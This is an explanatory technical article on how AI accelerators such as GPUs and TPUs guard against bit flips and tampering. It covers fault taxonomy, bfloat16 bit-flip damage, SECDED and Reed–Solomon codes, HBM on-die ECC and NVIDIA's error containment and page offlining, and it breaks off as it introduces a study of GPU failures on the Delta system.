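# Hardware safeguards in AI accelerators: error correction, secure design and their limits

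## What can go wrong in an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best-known kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), sold by NVIDIA and others, and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Companies train models on these chips, then use the same or similar ones to answer users' requests. For both jobs, the hardware must keep billions of stored numbers intact and run the instructions its users intended, so manufacturers build in safeguards. Error-correcting codes, which are extra bits stored with the data, repair some of the bits that change by accident. Checks on the start-up software, signed reports from the chip and encrypted execution guard against tampering. How much each safeguard helps depends on what has gone wrong and where.

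### Parts and layers

The arithmetic units do the calculating. According to NVIDIA, its Rubin GPU has 224 streaming multiprocessors, which divide the GPU's work among them, and 896 Tensor Cores, the circuits inside them that multiply matrices. A GPU schedules work across thousands of small cores as it runs, whereas a TPU, according to StorageReview's *Google announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*, has a few very large matrix units and follows a plan that a compiler worked out in advance.

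Numbers reach these units through several levels of storage. Registers hold the values in use. Caches, or on a TPU a scratchpad that software manages, hold what the units will need soon. Everything else sits in main memory, which is far larger and slower. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 128 megabytes of on-chip storage and 216 gigabytes of main memory for the TPU 8t. Data-centre accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. Many workstation cards use GDDR, separate memory chips on the circuit board. Both store each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the hardware has to keep renewing it. In the GDDR6 memory described in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the hardware refreshes every row of cells at least once every 32 milliseconds.

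Links carry data between chips and to the host, the ordinary computer that the accelerator plugs into. A Rubin GPU can exchange 3,600 gigabytes a second with other GPUs and up to 256 with its host over the standard PCIe connection. Google joins 9,600 TPU 8t chips into one "superpod".

The chip also contains small control processors that run firmware, which is software the manufacturer supplies for the device itself. On NVIDIA's chips, one of these processors, the GPU System Processor, takes over start-up and management tasks. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* explains that the processor's firmware files come with the driver, the privileged software on the host that operates the accelerator. The driver also sets up the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into places in physical memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how this keeps one user's program out of another's data. Anyone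 who controls the driver could therefore remove that protection.

The compiler sits above the driver and turns the code people write into instructions for a particular chip. NVIDIA's tools first produce PTX, which NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* calls an abstraction layer over the real hardware's instructions, and then translate PTX into machine code. This translation can happen while the application is running, so the exact instructions a GPU executes may not exist until moments before it executes them. NVIDIA puts the compiler for this second stage inside the driver.

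The top layer is the training code, which feeds in data, runs the model, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It adjusts them to decrease or increase a quantity called the training objective, such as a loss or a reward. The arithmetic units compute the objective through multiplication and addition, as they do everything else.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard engineering definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error.

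Suppose a charged particle strikes a memory cell that holds one bit of a model's weight and flips it from 0 to 1. The strike is the fault, and the wrong bit is the error. The software may overwrite the weight before anything reads it, in which case the error has no effect. Otherwise, the arithmetic units multiply by the wrong weight and pass the result on through the model. The effect may still fade before it reaches the output. The system has failed only if the error causes the model to give the user a wrong answer.

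The same event can be a failure at one level and a fault at another. When memory returns a wrong value, the memory has failed, and the arithmetic units that depend on it experience an external fault. This chain of failures and faults can extend to a whole data centre. Google's infrastructure chief Vahdat, quoted in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*, said of systems with tens of thousands of chips working in step that "if any one chip fails, computation stops."

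*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses "error" and "fault" differently. It follows an international standard in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is how that mistake appears in the software. The error then produces the fault, the reverse of the order in Avižienis and colleagues (2004). The 2004 order suits hardware better, because hardware problems often start without human action.

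### Where faults come from

A particle strike of this kind produces a soft error: a bit changes, but the circuit that held it is undamaged. Write the right value back and the cell works as before. As *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) notes, nobody has to replace any hardware. (Avižienis and colleagues use "soft error" more widely, for the effects of any fault that engineers cannot reproduce at will, some software bugs among them. Chip engineers usually mean the narrower thing.)

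A hardware defect is permanent, but it does not always cause errors. It may date from manufacture or develop as the chip ages. Suppose a logic gate should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, but one input is stuck at 0. The gate still gives the right answer for three of the four possible input combinations, and fails only when both inputs should be 1. Whether a real defect causes an error can depend on temperature, voltage and the data being processed, so a chip can pass a general test and then miscalculate in use. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), an account of faulty GPUs at ByteDance, describes such devices, many of which became faulty only as they aged.

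Silicon defects now appear to be a more common source of unnoticed wrong results than soft errors. Meta (2025) reports about one fault per million devices for bit flips from soft errors and about one per thousand for silent corruption, which it traces largely to defects in the silicon. The comparison is rough. Computer architect Dimitris Gizopoulos points out on the SIGARCH blog that "one in a thousand" counts the chips that can produce silent errors. It doesn't measure how often each chip does so, which is very hard to estimate.

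Other faults are deliberate. An attacker may corrupt memory, for instance by Rowhammer, which flips bits in one row of memory by rapidly activating the neighbouring rows, or may load different firmware instead. A deliberate fault can look physically the same as an accidental one. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of someone heating a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that get past its software security; a failed fan could heat the same cells. But an attacker chooses when and where the fault occurs. A safeguard that works because accidental errors are rare and scattered may not work against someone who can try repeatedly and keep the flips that help.

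Finally, design mistakes can occur in a circuit, in firmware or in any of the software above. Unlike the other causes, they are present in every copy. An operator can catch a particle strike by running a calculation on two chips and comparing the results, since the same accident is unlikely to affect both. But two chips with the same design mistake will give the same wrong answer. Avižienis and colleagues therefore consider identical copies adequate against physical faults but unsuitable against design faults that recur reliably, for which they recommend separately designed versions. They also describe specification faults, in which the system does exactly what its written specification requires, but the specification is wrong. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and they may disagree about whether it is a failure.

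### Alarms, silence and three kinds of harm

Whatever the cause, much depends on whether anything notices. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, use a classification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared standards for data-centre hardware:

- *Benign*: the fault leaves the program's output unaffected.
- *Corrected*: a protection such as an error-correcting code finds the error and repairs it.
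- *Detected but unrecoverable*: the hardware raises an alarm but cannot restore the right value.
- *Silent data corruption*: the output is wrong and the hardware raises no alarm.

A detected error usually causes a delay while someone restarts the job or replaces a machine. A silent error can do more harm. Meta reports that during training, corrupted values that stay within a plausible range spread across the cluster as if they were correct, and the run appears to progress while the model stops improving. The effects can take weeks or months to show.

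Security engineers also classify harms by whether they affect integrity, confidentiality or availability. Integrity means that nobody and nothing has improperly altered the system or its data. Confidentiality means that nobody has obtained information without authority. Availability means that the system is ready to do its work. One property can fail while the others hold. An intruder who copies a company's model weights breaches confidentiality without altering any data. A chip that halts on finding an error it cannot repair gives up availability to protect integrity, which is often the right tradeoff for a long training run. Safeguards cover these properties unevenly. NVIDIA's encrypted execution mode, for example, is designed to protect only confidentiality and integrity. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, note that an adversary who controls the host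 can still deny service at will.

### One number in sixteen bits

How much harm a wrong bit does depends largely on which bit it is. The format bfloat16, in common use for training and running language models, shows why. It stores a number in sixteen bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent $e$ and seven for a fraction $m$. For ordinary values the number is

$$x = (-1)^{s} \times 2^{\,e-127} \times 1.m$$

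where $1.m$ is a binary number between 1 and 2. The value 0.5 is $2^{-1}$, so its exponent field holds 126 and its fraction is zero.

| What flips | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 01111110 | 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 | 01111110 | 0000001 | about 0.504 |
| All seven fraction bits | 0 | 01111110 | 1111111 | about 0.996 |
| Sign bit | 1 | 01111110 | 0000000 | −0.5 |
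| Top exponent bit | 0 | 11111110 | 0000000 | about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ |

A bit flip can do far more damage in a number's exponent than in its fraction. The fraction bits are worth a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which add up to less than one, so flipping all seven cannot quite double the number. Flipping an exponent bit changes the power of two. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that flipping exponent bit $p$, counting from zero at the low end, multiplies or divides the value by $2^{2^p}$. The factors are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, up to $2^{128}$ for the top bit. A model adds up thousands of products at a time, and a term near $10^{38}$ swamps all the rest, while a change from 0.5 to 0.504 is close to the rounding that the format imposes anyway.

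The damage also depends on the direction of the flip, because a flip from 0 to 1 in the exponent enlarges the number and a flip from 1 to 0 shrinks it. If the top exponent bit of 4.0 flips, the result is about $10^{-38}$, which is effectively zero, so the error is no bigger than the original number. But every bfloat16 number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in that position, and most of the numbers in a neural network are small. *TrainSDC* (2026) uses this asymmetry to protect gradients, the quantities that determine how training adjusts each weight. It multiplies them all by a power of two during the calculation so that more of the dangerous bits are already 1, without changing the final adjustment.

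In experiments, flips in the upper exponent bits generally do the most damage, as the arithmetic suggests. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of a small language model, in one training step out of ten for 1,000 steps. Flips in the fraction and the sign made no noticeable difference, while flips in the upper exponent bits raised the model's loss or filled the calculation with "not a number", the code for an undefined result. For models in use, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) tested all sixteen bit positions over 2,400 trials and found that the damage generally rose from the lowest fraction bit to the top exponent bit, with the sign bit in between. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found the same pattern in float16, a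 related format with a shorter exponent than bfloat16. On one question-answering test, a flip in the top exponent bit cut a model's accuracy to about 63%, compared with 80 to 93% for flips elsewhere. The paper ranked bfloat16 as the more fragile format because its longer exponent allows larger changes in value.

The number of flips also matters, since more flips mean more chances of hitting a bad position. Ko and colleagues scattered random flips through Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing once one bit in a billion was wrong. That is roughly 130 flips among the weights, of which about eight would land on a top exponent bit. Real defects may hit exponent bits less often than random flips do. When Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in a data-center GPU, the exponent bits flipped least often, though most of the corrupted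 values had more than one wrong bit.

### Three questions

If a company trains a model and the result is bad, an investigation could first check whether the hardware stored and processed the bits correctly. A weight may have changed in memory, or a worn circuit may have multiplied wrongly. If every bit was right, the next check is whether the chip ran the intended program. Someone may have replaced the firmware or altered the training code, and the chip would then have run the substitute without any bit errors. If the company's own code ran exactly as written, the program itself may be wrong, either because the code contains a mistake or because its objective rewards something nobody wanted.

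## How error-correcting codes protect memory

A 1 caused by a particle strike looks the same as a 1 written by a program, so hardware can detect the error only by storing extra information with the data. An error-correcting code adds *check bits*, which a circuit calculates from the data at every write and tests against the data at every read. The data and its check bits together form a *code word*. Most combinations of bits are not code words, so if memory holds a combination that is not a code word, an error has occurred since the write.

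### Distance between code words

The simplest code is parity, a single check bit that makes the total number of 1s even. The data 1011 has three 1s, so its parity bit is 1. If one bit flips, the count becomes odd and the circuit detects an error, but it can't identify which bit flipped. If two bits flip, the count is even again and the circuit doesn't detect the error.

How many bit flips a code can detect or correct depends on how far apart its code words are. The *Hamming distance* between two words of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. Let $d$ be the smallest distance between any two code words. Fewer than $d$ flips cannot turn one code word into another, so the code can detect up to $d-1$ flips. To correct an error, the circuit picks the nearest code word, which is sure to be the original only if there were at most $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ flips.

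Parity has distance 2, so it can detect one flip but can't correct any. A code of distance 3 can correct one flip or detect two, but it can't do both at once, because a word two flips away from the right code word may be one flip away from a wrong one. A code of distance 4 can do both. This is called SECDED, for single-error correction and double-error detection. Two flips leave the word at least two flips from every code word, so a circuit that repairs only single flips reports an error instead of attempting a repair. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls SECDED the most common code for main memory.

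### A code small enough to work by hand

Richard Hamming published the first codes of this family in 1950 while working at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where an unreliable punched-card reader kept spoiling his jobs. The extended Hamming (8,4) code stores four data bits in eight. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold data, positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, and the eighth bit is a parity bit over the whole word.

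Each of the three numbered check bits makes the number of 1s even in a group of four positions:

- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7;
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7;
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The binary form of each position determines which checks cover it. Position 5 is 101, or 4 + 1, so checks 4 and 1 cover it. For the data 1011, position 3 holds 1, position 5 holds 0, and positions 6 and 7 hold 1. Check 1 must be 0, check 2 must be 1 and check 4 must be 0, which gives 0110011. That word has an even number of 1s, so the eighth bit is 0.

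On a read, the circuit recounts the 1s in each group and checks which counts have become odd. The pattern of results is called the *syndrome*. Adding the numbers assigned to the failed checks gives a bit position, and the overall parity shows whether an odd or an even number of bits flipped.

| Flipped positions | Failed checks | Position they give | Overall parity | What the circuit does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
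| None | None | 0 | Even | Passes the data on |
| 5 | 4 and 1 | 5 | Odd | Flips position 5 back; the data is right |
| 5 and 6 | 2 and 1 | 3 | Even | Raises an alarm and repairs nothing |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 1 | 1 | Odd | Flips position 1 and reports success |

With two flips, the failed checks point to position 3, where nothing is wrong. The even parity keeps the circuit from acting on this.

With three flips the parity is odd again, and the circuit cannot distinguish this case from a single flip at position 1. The three flips have turned 0110011 into 0100110. The circuit then flips position 1 as well, which is called a miscorrection, and gets 1100110, the valid code word for the data 0110. Three of the four data bits are now wrong, but every check passes and the log shows one corrected error. If position 1 had originally flipped along with the other three, the circuit would have found nothing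 to correct.

The same thing happens whatever the data, because the syndrome depends only on which bits flipped. Engineers write the checks as a table $H$ with one row per check and one column per bit. A code word $c$ satisfies $Hc^{\top}=0$. If an error pattern $e$ changes it to $y=c+e$, with addition in which $1+1=0$, the syndrome is

$$s = Hy^{\top} = Hc^{\top} + He^{\top} = He^{\top}.$$

It is simply the sum of the columns at the flipped positions. Columns 3, 5 and 7 add up to column 1.

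### What the check bits cost

Four check bits for four data bits would double the size of a memory, but the proportion falls quickly in longer words. *Implicit Memory Tagging* (Sullivan, Ibn Ziad and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule for single-error correction: $R$ check bits can serve a word of up to $2^R-1$ bits, including the check bits. A word with 64 data bits needs seven check bits, because six provide only 63 distinct numbers. Seven provide 127, enough to give each of the word's 71 bits its own number. Adding the overall parity bit brings the total to eight check bits for 64 data bits, an overhead of 12.5%.

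A SECDED code for 128 data bits needs nine check bits, eight numbered ones plus the parity bit. Seven numbered check bits are too few because they can number only 127 positions, and the data and check bits would fill 128 + 7 = 135. Rearranging the checks doesn't help, because a SECDED code with $R$ check bits can have at most $2^{R-1}$ bits in its word, which for eight check bits is 128, including the check bits themselves. Eight check bits on 128 data bits can still correct every single flip, but they cannot also detect every double flip.

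| Data bits | Check bits | Overhead | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% | SECDED |
| 64 | 8 | 12.5% | SECDED |
| 128 | 8 | 6.25% | Corrects single flips only |
| 128 | 9 | 7.0% | SECDED |
| 256 | 10 | 3.9% | SECDED |

Longer words need fewer check bits per bit of data, but two errors are more likely to fall in the same word. Also, when a program changes only part of a word, the hardware must read the rest before it can calculate new check bits.

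Practical circuits often use a variant called a Hsiao code, which assigns each bit a different combination of an odd number of checks. One flip then makes an odd number of checks fail and two flips make an even number fail, so the code doesn't need a separate parity bit. Eight checks give 128 odd combinations, and a word with 64 data bits uses 72 of them, one for each data bit and check bit. Three flips also make an odd number of checks fail. If triple errors spread evenly over the 128 combinations, about 56% of them match the combination of a bit that did not flip, and the circuit miscorrects the word by flipping that bit and reports a repair. The other 44% raise an alarm.

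Spare check bits make it much less likely that an error of more than two bits will be mistaken for a single flipped bit. GPU memory commonly provides 16 check bits for 256 data bits, six more than SECDED requires. Sixteen check bits can produce 65,536 results, and only 272 of them correspond to a single flipped bit. Ko and colleagues put the resulting detection rate for errors of more than two bits at about 99.6%.

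### Where accelerators use them

In *system-level* ECC, the memory controller on the processor adds check bits when it writes data and tests them when it reads the data back. This protects both the memory cells and the wires between them and the processor. According to Sullivan and colleagues in *Implicit Memory Tagging*, GPUs built for computing rather than graphics use ECC for all their major storage, including caches and registers. *Measuring the Radiation Reliability of SRAM Structures in GPUs Designed for HPC* tested GPU caches and register files in a neutron beam at Los Alamos and found that the newer chips of the time were much less sensitive than the previous generation.

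Error-correcting codes don't protect calculations. The hardware checks a number, sends it to an arithmetic unit without its check bits, and calculates new check bits for the result. If the unit multiplies wrongly, the new check bits match the wrong product, so later checks don't detect the mistake.

HBM has built-in room for check bits. Sullivan and colleagues report that HBM3 supplies two bytes of them for every 32 bytes of data. GDDR6 has no such room, so the GPU uses some ordinary memory instead. They estimated the loss at 6.25% by switching ECC on in an NVIDIA T4 and measuring the drop in available memory. On a 48-gigabyte card, that would be three gigabytes. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) point out in *GPUHammer* that ECC can also slow the GPU, and cloud providers including AWS and Google let customers turn it off.

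NVIDIA has not documented how its GDDR6 code is laid out. The 6.25% fits two check bytes for every 32 bytes of data, but the code could divide them in different ways. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues infer from earlier analyses that each 16 bytes of data has its own one-byte SECDED code. However, full SECDED on 128 data bits needs nine check bits, and one byte supplies only eight, so either the code does less than SECDED or the layout is different. *Implicit Memory Tagging*, a paper by NVIDIA researchers, instead assumes a single code word with 16 check bits for all 32 bytes. The layout affects how often errors are miscorrected. By the kind of count used above, roughly half of all triple errors would be miscorrected with eight check bits on 128 data bits, compared with under 1% for a well-chosen code with 16 check bits on 256.

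Even a good code needs some help against time. A word that nobody reads for weeks may collect one flip and later another. The regular refresh of the memory doesn't prevent this, since it recharges each cell to the value it currently holds, right or wrong. *Scrubbing* does: the hardware works through memory in the background, reads each word, corrects it if necessary and writes it back. Suppose the bits of an $n$-bit word flip independently at a rate $\lambda$ and the scrubber comes round every $T$ hours. The chance of two flips in one round is about $(n\lambda T)^2/2$. Over a long period $L$ there are $L/T$ rounds, so the expected number of double errors is about

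$$\frac{L}{T}\cdot\frac{(n\lambda T)^2}{2}=\frac{L\,n^2\lambda^2\,T}{2}.$$

If a code can correct only one flipped bit per word, scrubbing twice as often halves the rate at which separate flips build up into an uncorrectable error. More frequent scrubbing doesn't help when a single event flips two bits in the same word, because the code can't correct that error even immediately after it occurs.

### The argument for SECDED and its premises

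The usual argument that SECDED is enough for a memory with more than a trillion bits assumes that errors are rare, that one flip doesn't make another more likely, and that errors are spread randomly across words. Under these assumptions, almost every damaged word has exactly one wrong bit, which the code corrects. A few have two, which it detects, and words with three hardly ever occur.

If bits flip rarely and independently, almost every damaged word has just one wrong bit. Let each bit flip with probability $q$ between one check and the next. A 72-bit word then has exactly one flip with probability about $72q$, two with probability about $2{,}556\,q^2$ and three with probability about $59{,}640\,q^3$. If $q$ is one in a billion, about one damaged word in 28 million has two or more wrong bits.

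The assumption that errors are rare holds fairly well for a single chip. Ko and colleagues cite Meta's 54-day training run for its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, in which uncorrectable HBM3 errors interrupted the job 72 times. At that rate, one GPU would run for about 34 years between such errors, though the cluster averaged one every 18 hours. Older stacked memory did worse. Ko and colleagues compare a study of HBM2 in Huawei's accelerators, which found 35 errors per device per month, with one of DDR4 server memory at ByteDance, which found 0.07. This factor of 500 is rough, because the workloads differed and a single permanent fault can cause many logged errors in memory that the processor reads so fast. The argument would still hold if flips were a thousand times more common, since only one damaged word in 28,000 would have two, as long as the flips were independent.

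The assumption that bit flips occur at random positions does not always hold. A defective cell repeatedly causes errors at the same address, and the usual fix is to stop using that part of the memory. An attacker who can choose where the flips occur deliberately violates the assumption.

Clustered errors are not independent. A single failed component can corrupt every cell it serves, causing several flips in the same word at once. Even if such failures are rare and strike at random locations in memory, multiplying probabilities to get $q^2$ and $q^3$ from $q$ is wrong, because the flips share a cause.

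Oles et al. (2024) found a different departure from pure chance in over two and a half years of operational records from the Summit supercomputer. Using power and temperature readings from all 27,756 of its GPUs, they found strong relationships between certain patterns of operation and double-bit errors in HBM2. If errors share causes in how people run the machine, they are not independent. This doesn't show that the two flips in any one word had a common cause, and the best evidence on that question comes from particle beam tests.

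### HBM2 in a neutron beam

Cosmic rays produce neutrons when they hit the atmosphere, and some of these reach the ground and change the data stored in memory cells. Waiting for enough of these errors to study would take years, so Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, exposed the HBM2 memory of a compute-class GPU to a beam of high-energy neutrons. STFC, the British research body that runs the beam, shows NVIDIA V100 GPUs in its path in *NVIDIA uses ChipIr to reduce errors in GPU systems* (2022).

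The researchers first found that some errors recurred intermittently, which soft errors should not do. They traced these errors to cells that the intense beam had damaged, filtered them out, and published advice on how others could do the same.

Among the soft errors that remained, about 74% changed a single bit. Nearly 23% changed several bits of the same byte, and about 2% affected more than three bits spread over the transfer. Roughly a quarter of the errors therefore involved more than one bit, compared with a few in a hundred million under the independent model above. The researchers attribute the clustering to the structure of the memory, in which neighbouring cells share circuits.

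Clustering makes SECDED less effective, but designers can build codes that exploit it. If most multi-bit errors stay inside one byte, a code that can repair any single byte would correct nearly 97% of the errors the beam caused. Sullivan and colleagues designed several codes around the patterns they saw. Compared with SECDED, these codes lowered the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude and produced up to 7.87 times fewer uncorrectable errors. They needed no additional check bits, and the researchers expected probably no loss of speed, but the circuits were somewhat larger and more complex.

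These results are for memory that is now several generations old. The HBM2 tested had no error correction inside the memory chips, and it had 32 check bits for every 256 bits of data, twice what the controller gets in HBM3. The beam test also didn't measure faults from defects and wear, which Kim and colleagues report increasingly outweigh soft errors as memory cells shrink. The clustering of errors does carry over to newer memory. Kim and colleagues cite recent measurements of DDR5, the current server memory, in which most errors stayed within a small physical area, typically up to 16 bits per access, because adjacent blocks of cells share a driver circuit.

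### Correcting whole symbols

A code that repairs clusters of errors treats a group of bits as one unit, called a *symbol*. Reed–Solomon codes, the best-known family, can correct any $t$ wrong symbols with $2t$ extra ones, however many bits have changed inside each symbol. Eight flips in one 8-bit symbol therefore count as one error, while two flips in different symbols count as two.

Server makers use error-correcting codes that can survive the loss of an entire memory chip, a protection known as *chipkill*. A server's memory module spreads each word of data over many chips. If the code groups the bits from one chip into one symbol, each word loses only one symbol when a chip dies, and the code can rebuild it from the others. AMD's version, as Kim and colleagues describe it, forms each 8-bit symbol from two successive 4-bit transfers from the same chip, and uses two extra chips for redundancy.

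Chip-level failures are common enough to justify the expense of chipkill. *Unraveling codes* (2024) cites a study of DDR4 memory from two vendors in which 9.6% and 16.7% of errors extended beyond part of a row, in some cases perhaps to all the data the chip supplied. Even with chipkill, current servers mostly tolerate only one or two wrong symbols at a time, according to *Addressing multiple bit/symbol errors in DRAM subsystem*, and may not detect errors in more symbols, such as when several chips or the shared wiring fail.

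HBM can't use chipkill because an accelerator fetches all 32 bytes of an access from a single memory device, which saves power and gains speed. If that device fails, no other device holds data from which to rebuild the lost bytes. Chipkill also requires 25% more memory devices in DDR5 servers, while an HBM controller has only 6.25% extra capacity for error correction.

Sixteen check bits are also enough for a Reed–Solomon code that repairs any one damaged byte among the 32. A byte can go wrong in 255 ways, and the code word has 34 bytes including the check bytes, so the circuit treats 8,670 of the 65,536 possible syndromes as repairable errors, compared with 272 for SECDED. More unrepairable errors therefore look repairable, and Ko and colleagues give their detection rate as 86.8%, down from 99.6% with SECDED. With a fixed number of check bits, repairing more kinds of error increases the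 risk of miscorrection.

### Error correction inside the memory chip

Memory makers have added their own layer of protection, called *on-die* ECC, which uses hidden check bits and circuits inside the memory chip to correct data before it leaves. DDR5 has a light version, with eight check bits for every 128 data bits, that can correct only single-bit flips. HBM3 has a much stronger version that can correct any one aligned group of 16 bits but needs 12.5% extra hidden storage. GDDR7, the successor to GDDR6, also corrects errors on the die, and its standard adds a scrubbing mode and a way to report errors to the processor as they happen.

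Manufacturers use on-die ECC partly to make memory more reliable in the field and partly so they can sell chips with a few bad cells as good ones. As memory cells shrink, it gets harder to make a chip without a single weak cell. Kim and colleagues add that manufacturers deliberately hide these internal repairs from customers. An operator checking whether a chip is getting worse therefore sees only the errors that the on-die code failed to fix.

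Adding error correction inside a memory chip can make double-bit errors harder to detect. On its own, the memory controller's SECDED code detects all of them. But when the chip has an on-die code that can correct only one bit, that code mistakenly flips a third bit in about 45% of double-bit errors, according to earlier work that Kim and colleagues cite. The controller then receives a triple-bit error, and its code miscorrects about 55% of those. As a result, about a quarter of double-bit errors become undetected wrong data.

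DDR5 avoids the worst of this with a rule called *bounded fault*, which HBM4's on-die code lacks. Designers choose the columns of $H$ so that a mistaken on-die repair always falls within the same small region, usually 16 bits, as the original error. If the controller's code treats that region as one symbol, the extra flipped bit doesn't increase the number of symbols it has to correct.

The on-die code in HBM also cannot correct some faults. It does not cover the vertical connections between the stacked chips or the input and output circuits. In one field study of HBM3, the controllers still reported a substantial number of errors with on-die correction active. Even within the area the code covers, a fault can affect more bits than it can repair. Ko and colleagues describe a driver circuit in HBM3 that serves 32 bits in each access, twice as many as the on-die code can repair.

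Data can also be corrupted on its way into memory. The controller tests the check bits only when it reads the data, so a corrupted write may go undetected for a long time. Most recent memory types therefore check each transfer, and the sender repeats it if the check fails. HBM checks transfers with a parity bit for every 32 data lines.

### The codes in current chips

Outsiders know little about which codes today's accelerators run. NVIDIA lists correction of single-bit errors among the features of its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, along with a 10% improvement in the coverage of errors that used to be uncorrectable. It doesn't say which code does this or how the check bits are divided. Specialists also disagree about how manufacturers use the controller's 16 check bits. In two May 2026 papers with a shared senior author, Ko and colleagues wrote that GPU vendors often prefer SECDED, while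 Kim and colleagues wrote that most HBM systems use a cyclic redundancy check, which detects errors but can't correct them.

Using the controller's code only to detect errors makes sense if the on-die code has already corrected most of the small ones. A 16-bit cyclic redundancy check misses about 0.002% of errors, compared with about 0.4% for SECDED, because it uses none of its syndromes for correction. The drawback for the operator is more interruptions, since every error that gets past the memory chip now stops the job.

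Both papers propose better ways to use the same few check bits. In *Cerberus*, the controller would calculate one set of 32 check bits that all the layers share. The memory chip would use half of them to repair single flips, under a bounded-fault rule. The controller would use all 32 to repair either one 16-bit symbol or any two flipped bits, and would detect 99.97% of more severe errors. The total overhead would be 12.5%, compared with 18.8% for HBM4. The main difficulty may well be commercial, because processor and memory manufacturers would have to agree on one code.

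RangeGuard, proposed by Ko and colleagues, repairs damaged numbers approximately rather than exactly. It sorts numbers into ranges by size and calculates check bits for the range labels alone. A 32-bit number may need only a 4-bit label, so 16 check bits can protect all the labels in a 32-byte block and repair two of them. When damage moves a number into a different range, say from 0.5 to $10^{38}$, the circuit restores the label and replaces the number with a typical value from the correct range. Changes within a range are not corrected. In simulations, a single flipped bit could ruin a small Llama model without this protection. With it, the model kept working with one wrong bit in a million and lost only a little accuracy at one in 100,000.

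Neural networks usually tolerate small errors in their weights, but program code, memory addresses and some other data must be recovered exactly. The design therefore protects these with an ordinary exact code such as SECDED.

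## What happens when an error cannot be corrected

When an error-correcting code detects an error in a word but can't repair it, the hardware can't determine what the word should be, so the original data are lost. The GPU and its driver then try to stop the wrong data from spreading and to avoid using the bad memory again, and the software redoes the lost work from an older copy.

### One error in an NVIDIA GPU

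Suppose two customers share an H100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation, and one customer's program reads a word with two flipped bits. According to NVIDIA (2023), *error containment* stops the bad data from spreading and terminates the program that read it, while the other customer's program continues at full speed and accuracy. The driver logs the event under a numbered code called an Xid. Xid 94 means containment worked, and Xid 95 means it failed, in which case the error may have affected every program on the GPU and the operator has to reset the GPU.

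The driver then finds the page that contains the error and stops giving that page to programs, which is called *dynamic page offlining*. A page is a block of memory that the page tables map as a unit. Offlining a page doesn't require a reset, so the first customer can restart on the same GPU straight away, with slightly less memory.

Each bank of HBM, a grid of memory cells, has spare rows. The driver records the faulty row in permanent storage on the card, but the hardware doesn't replace it with a spare until the next reset. This *row remapping* lasts for the life of the GPU, and the offlined page comes back into use. NVIDIA's monitoring tools count the recorded entries, so the total can include rows that the hardware hasn't replaced yet.

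Some GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation can also replace a whole memory channel, a section of the memory with its own connection to the processor. According to NVIDIA's *RAS Repair*, the GPU does this after a third uncorrectable error in a bank that has already had two rows remapped, provided a spare channel exists. The replacement takes effect after a reboot. A cruder repair on certain Hopper GPUs uses a diagnostic program to permanently disable a faulty channel by programming fuses in the chip. NVIDIA warned customers that GPUs repaired this way failed attestation with older drivers, because they no longer matched the hardware measurements those drivers expected.

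Many NVIDIA cards lack some of these steps. NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* lists containment and page offlining for the large data-centre chips of the Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations, such as the A100 and H100. The Ada chips and the smaller Ampere chips, including the one in the A40, have only row remapping. Without containment, one uncorrectable error can stop every job on the card, as it did on data-centre GPUs before the A100.

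### When to replace the card

Row remapping can't go on forever. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, which governs returns of faulty cards, the GPU sets a failure flag if an uncorrectable error calls for remapping in any of these cases:

- the bank already has eight rows remapped for uncorrectable errors;
- the faulty row is itself one that the GPU has already remapped;
- the GPU has reached 512 such remappings in total.

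NVIDIA's diagnostic tool must then confirm the flag before the card qualifies for replacement.

The rules for on-chip memory are different because some of it has only parity bits, which cannot correct even a single flipped bit. Background radiation will cause occasional uncorrectable errors there even in a healthy chip. A card qualifies for replacement after more than four distinct uncorrectable errors in one address bank of parity-protected memory, or more than two where the memory has SECDED. The lower limit for SECDED makes sense because a random particle strike is much less likely to cause an error that it cannot correct.

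### How recovery worked on two generations of GPU

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) examined how well these mechanisms worked on Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois. The study used logs from 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours.

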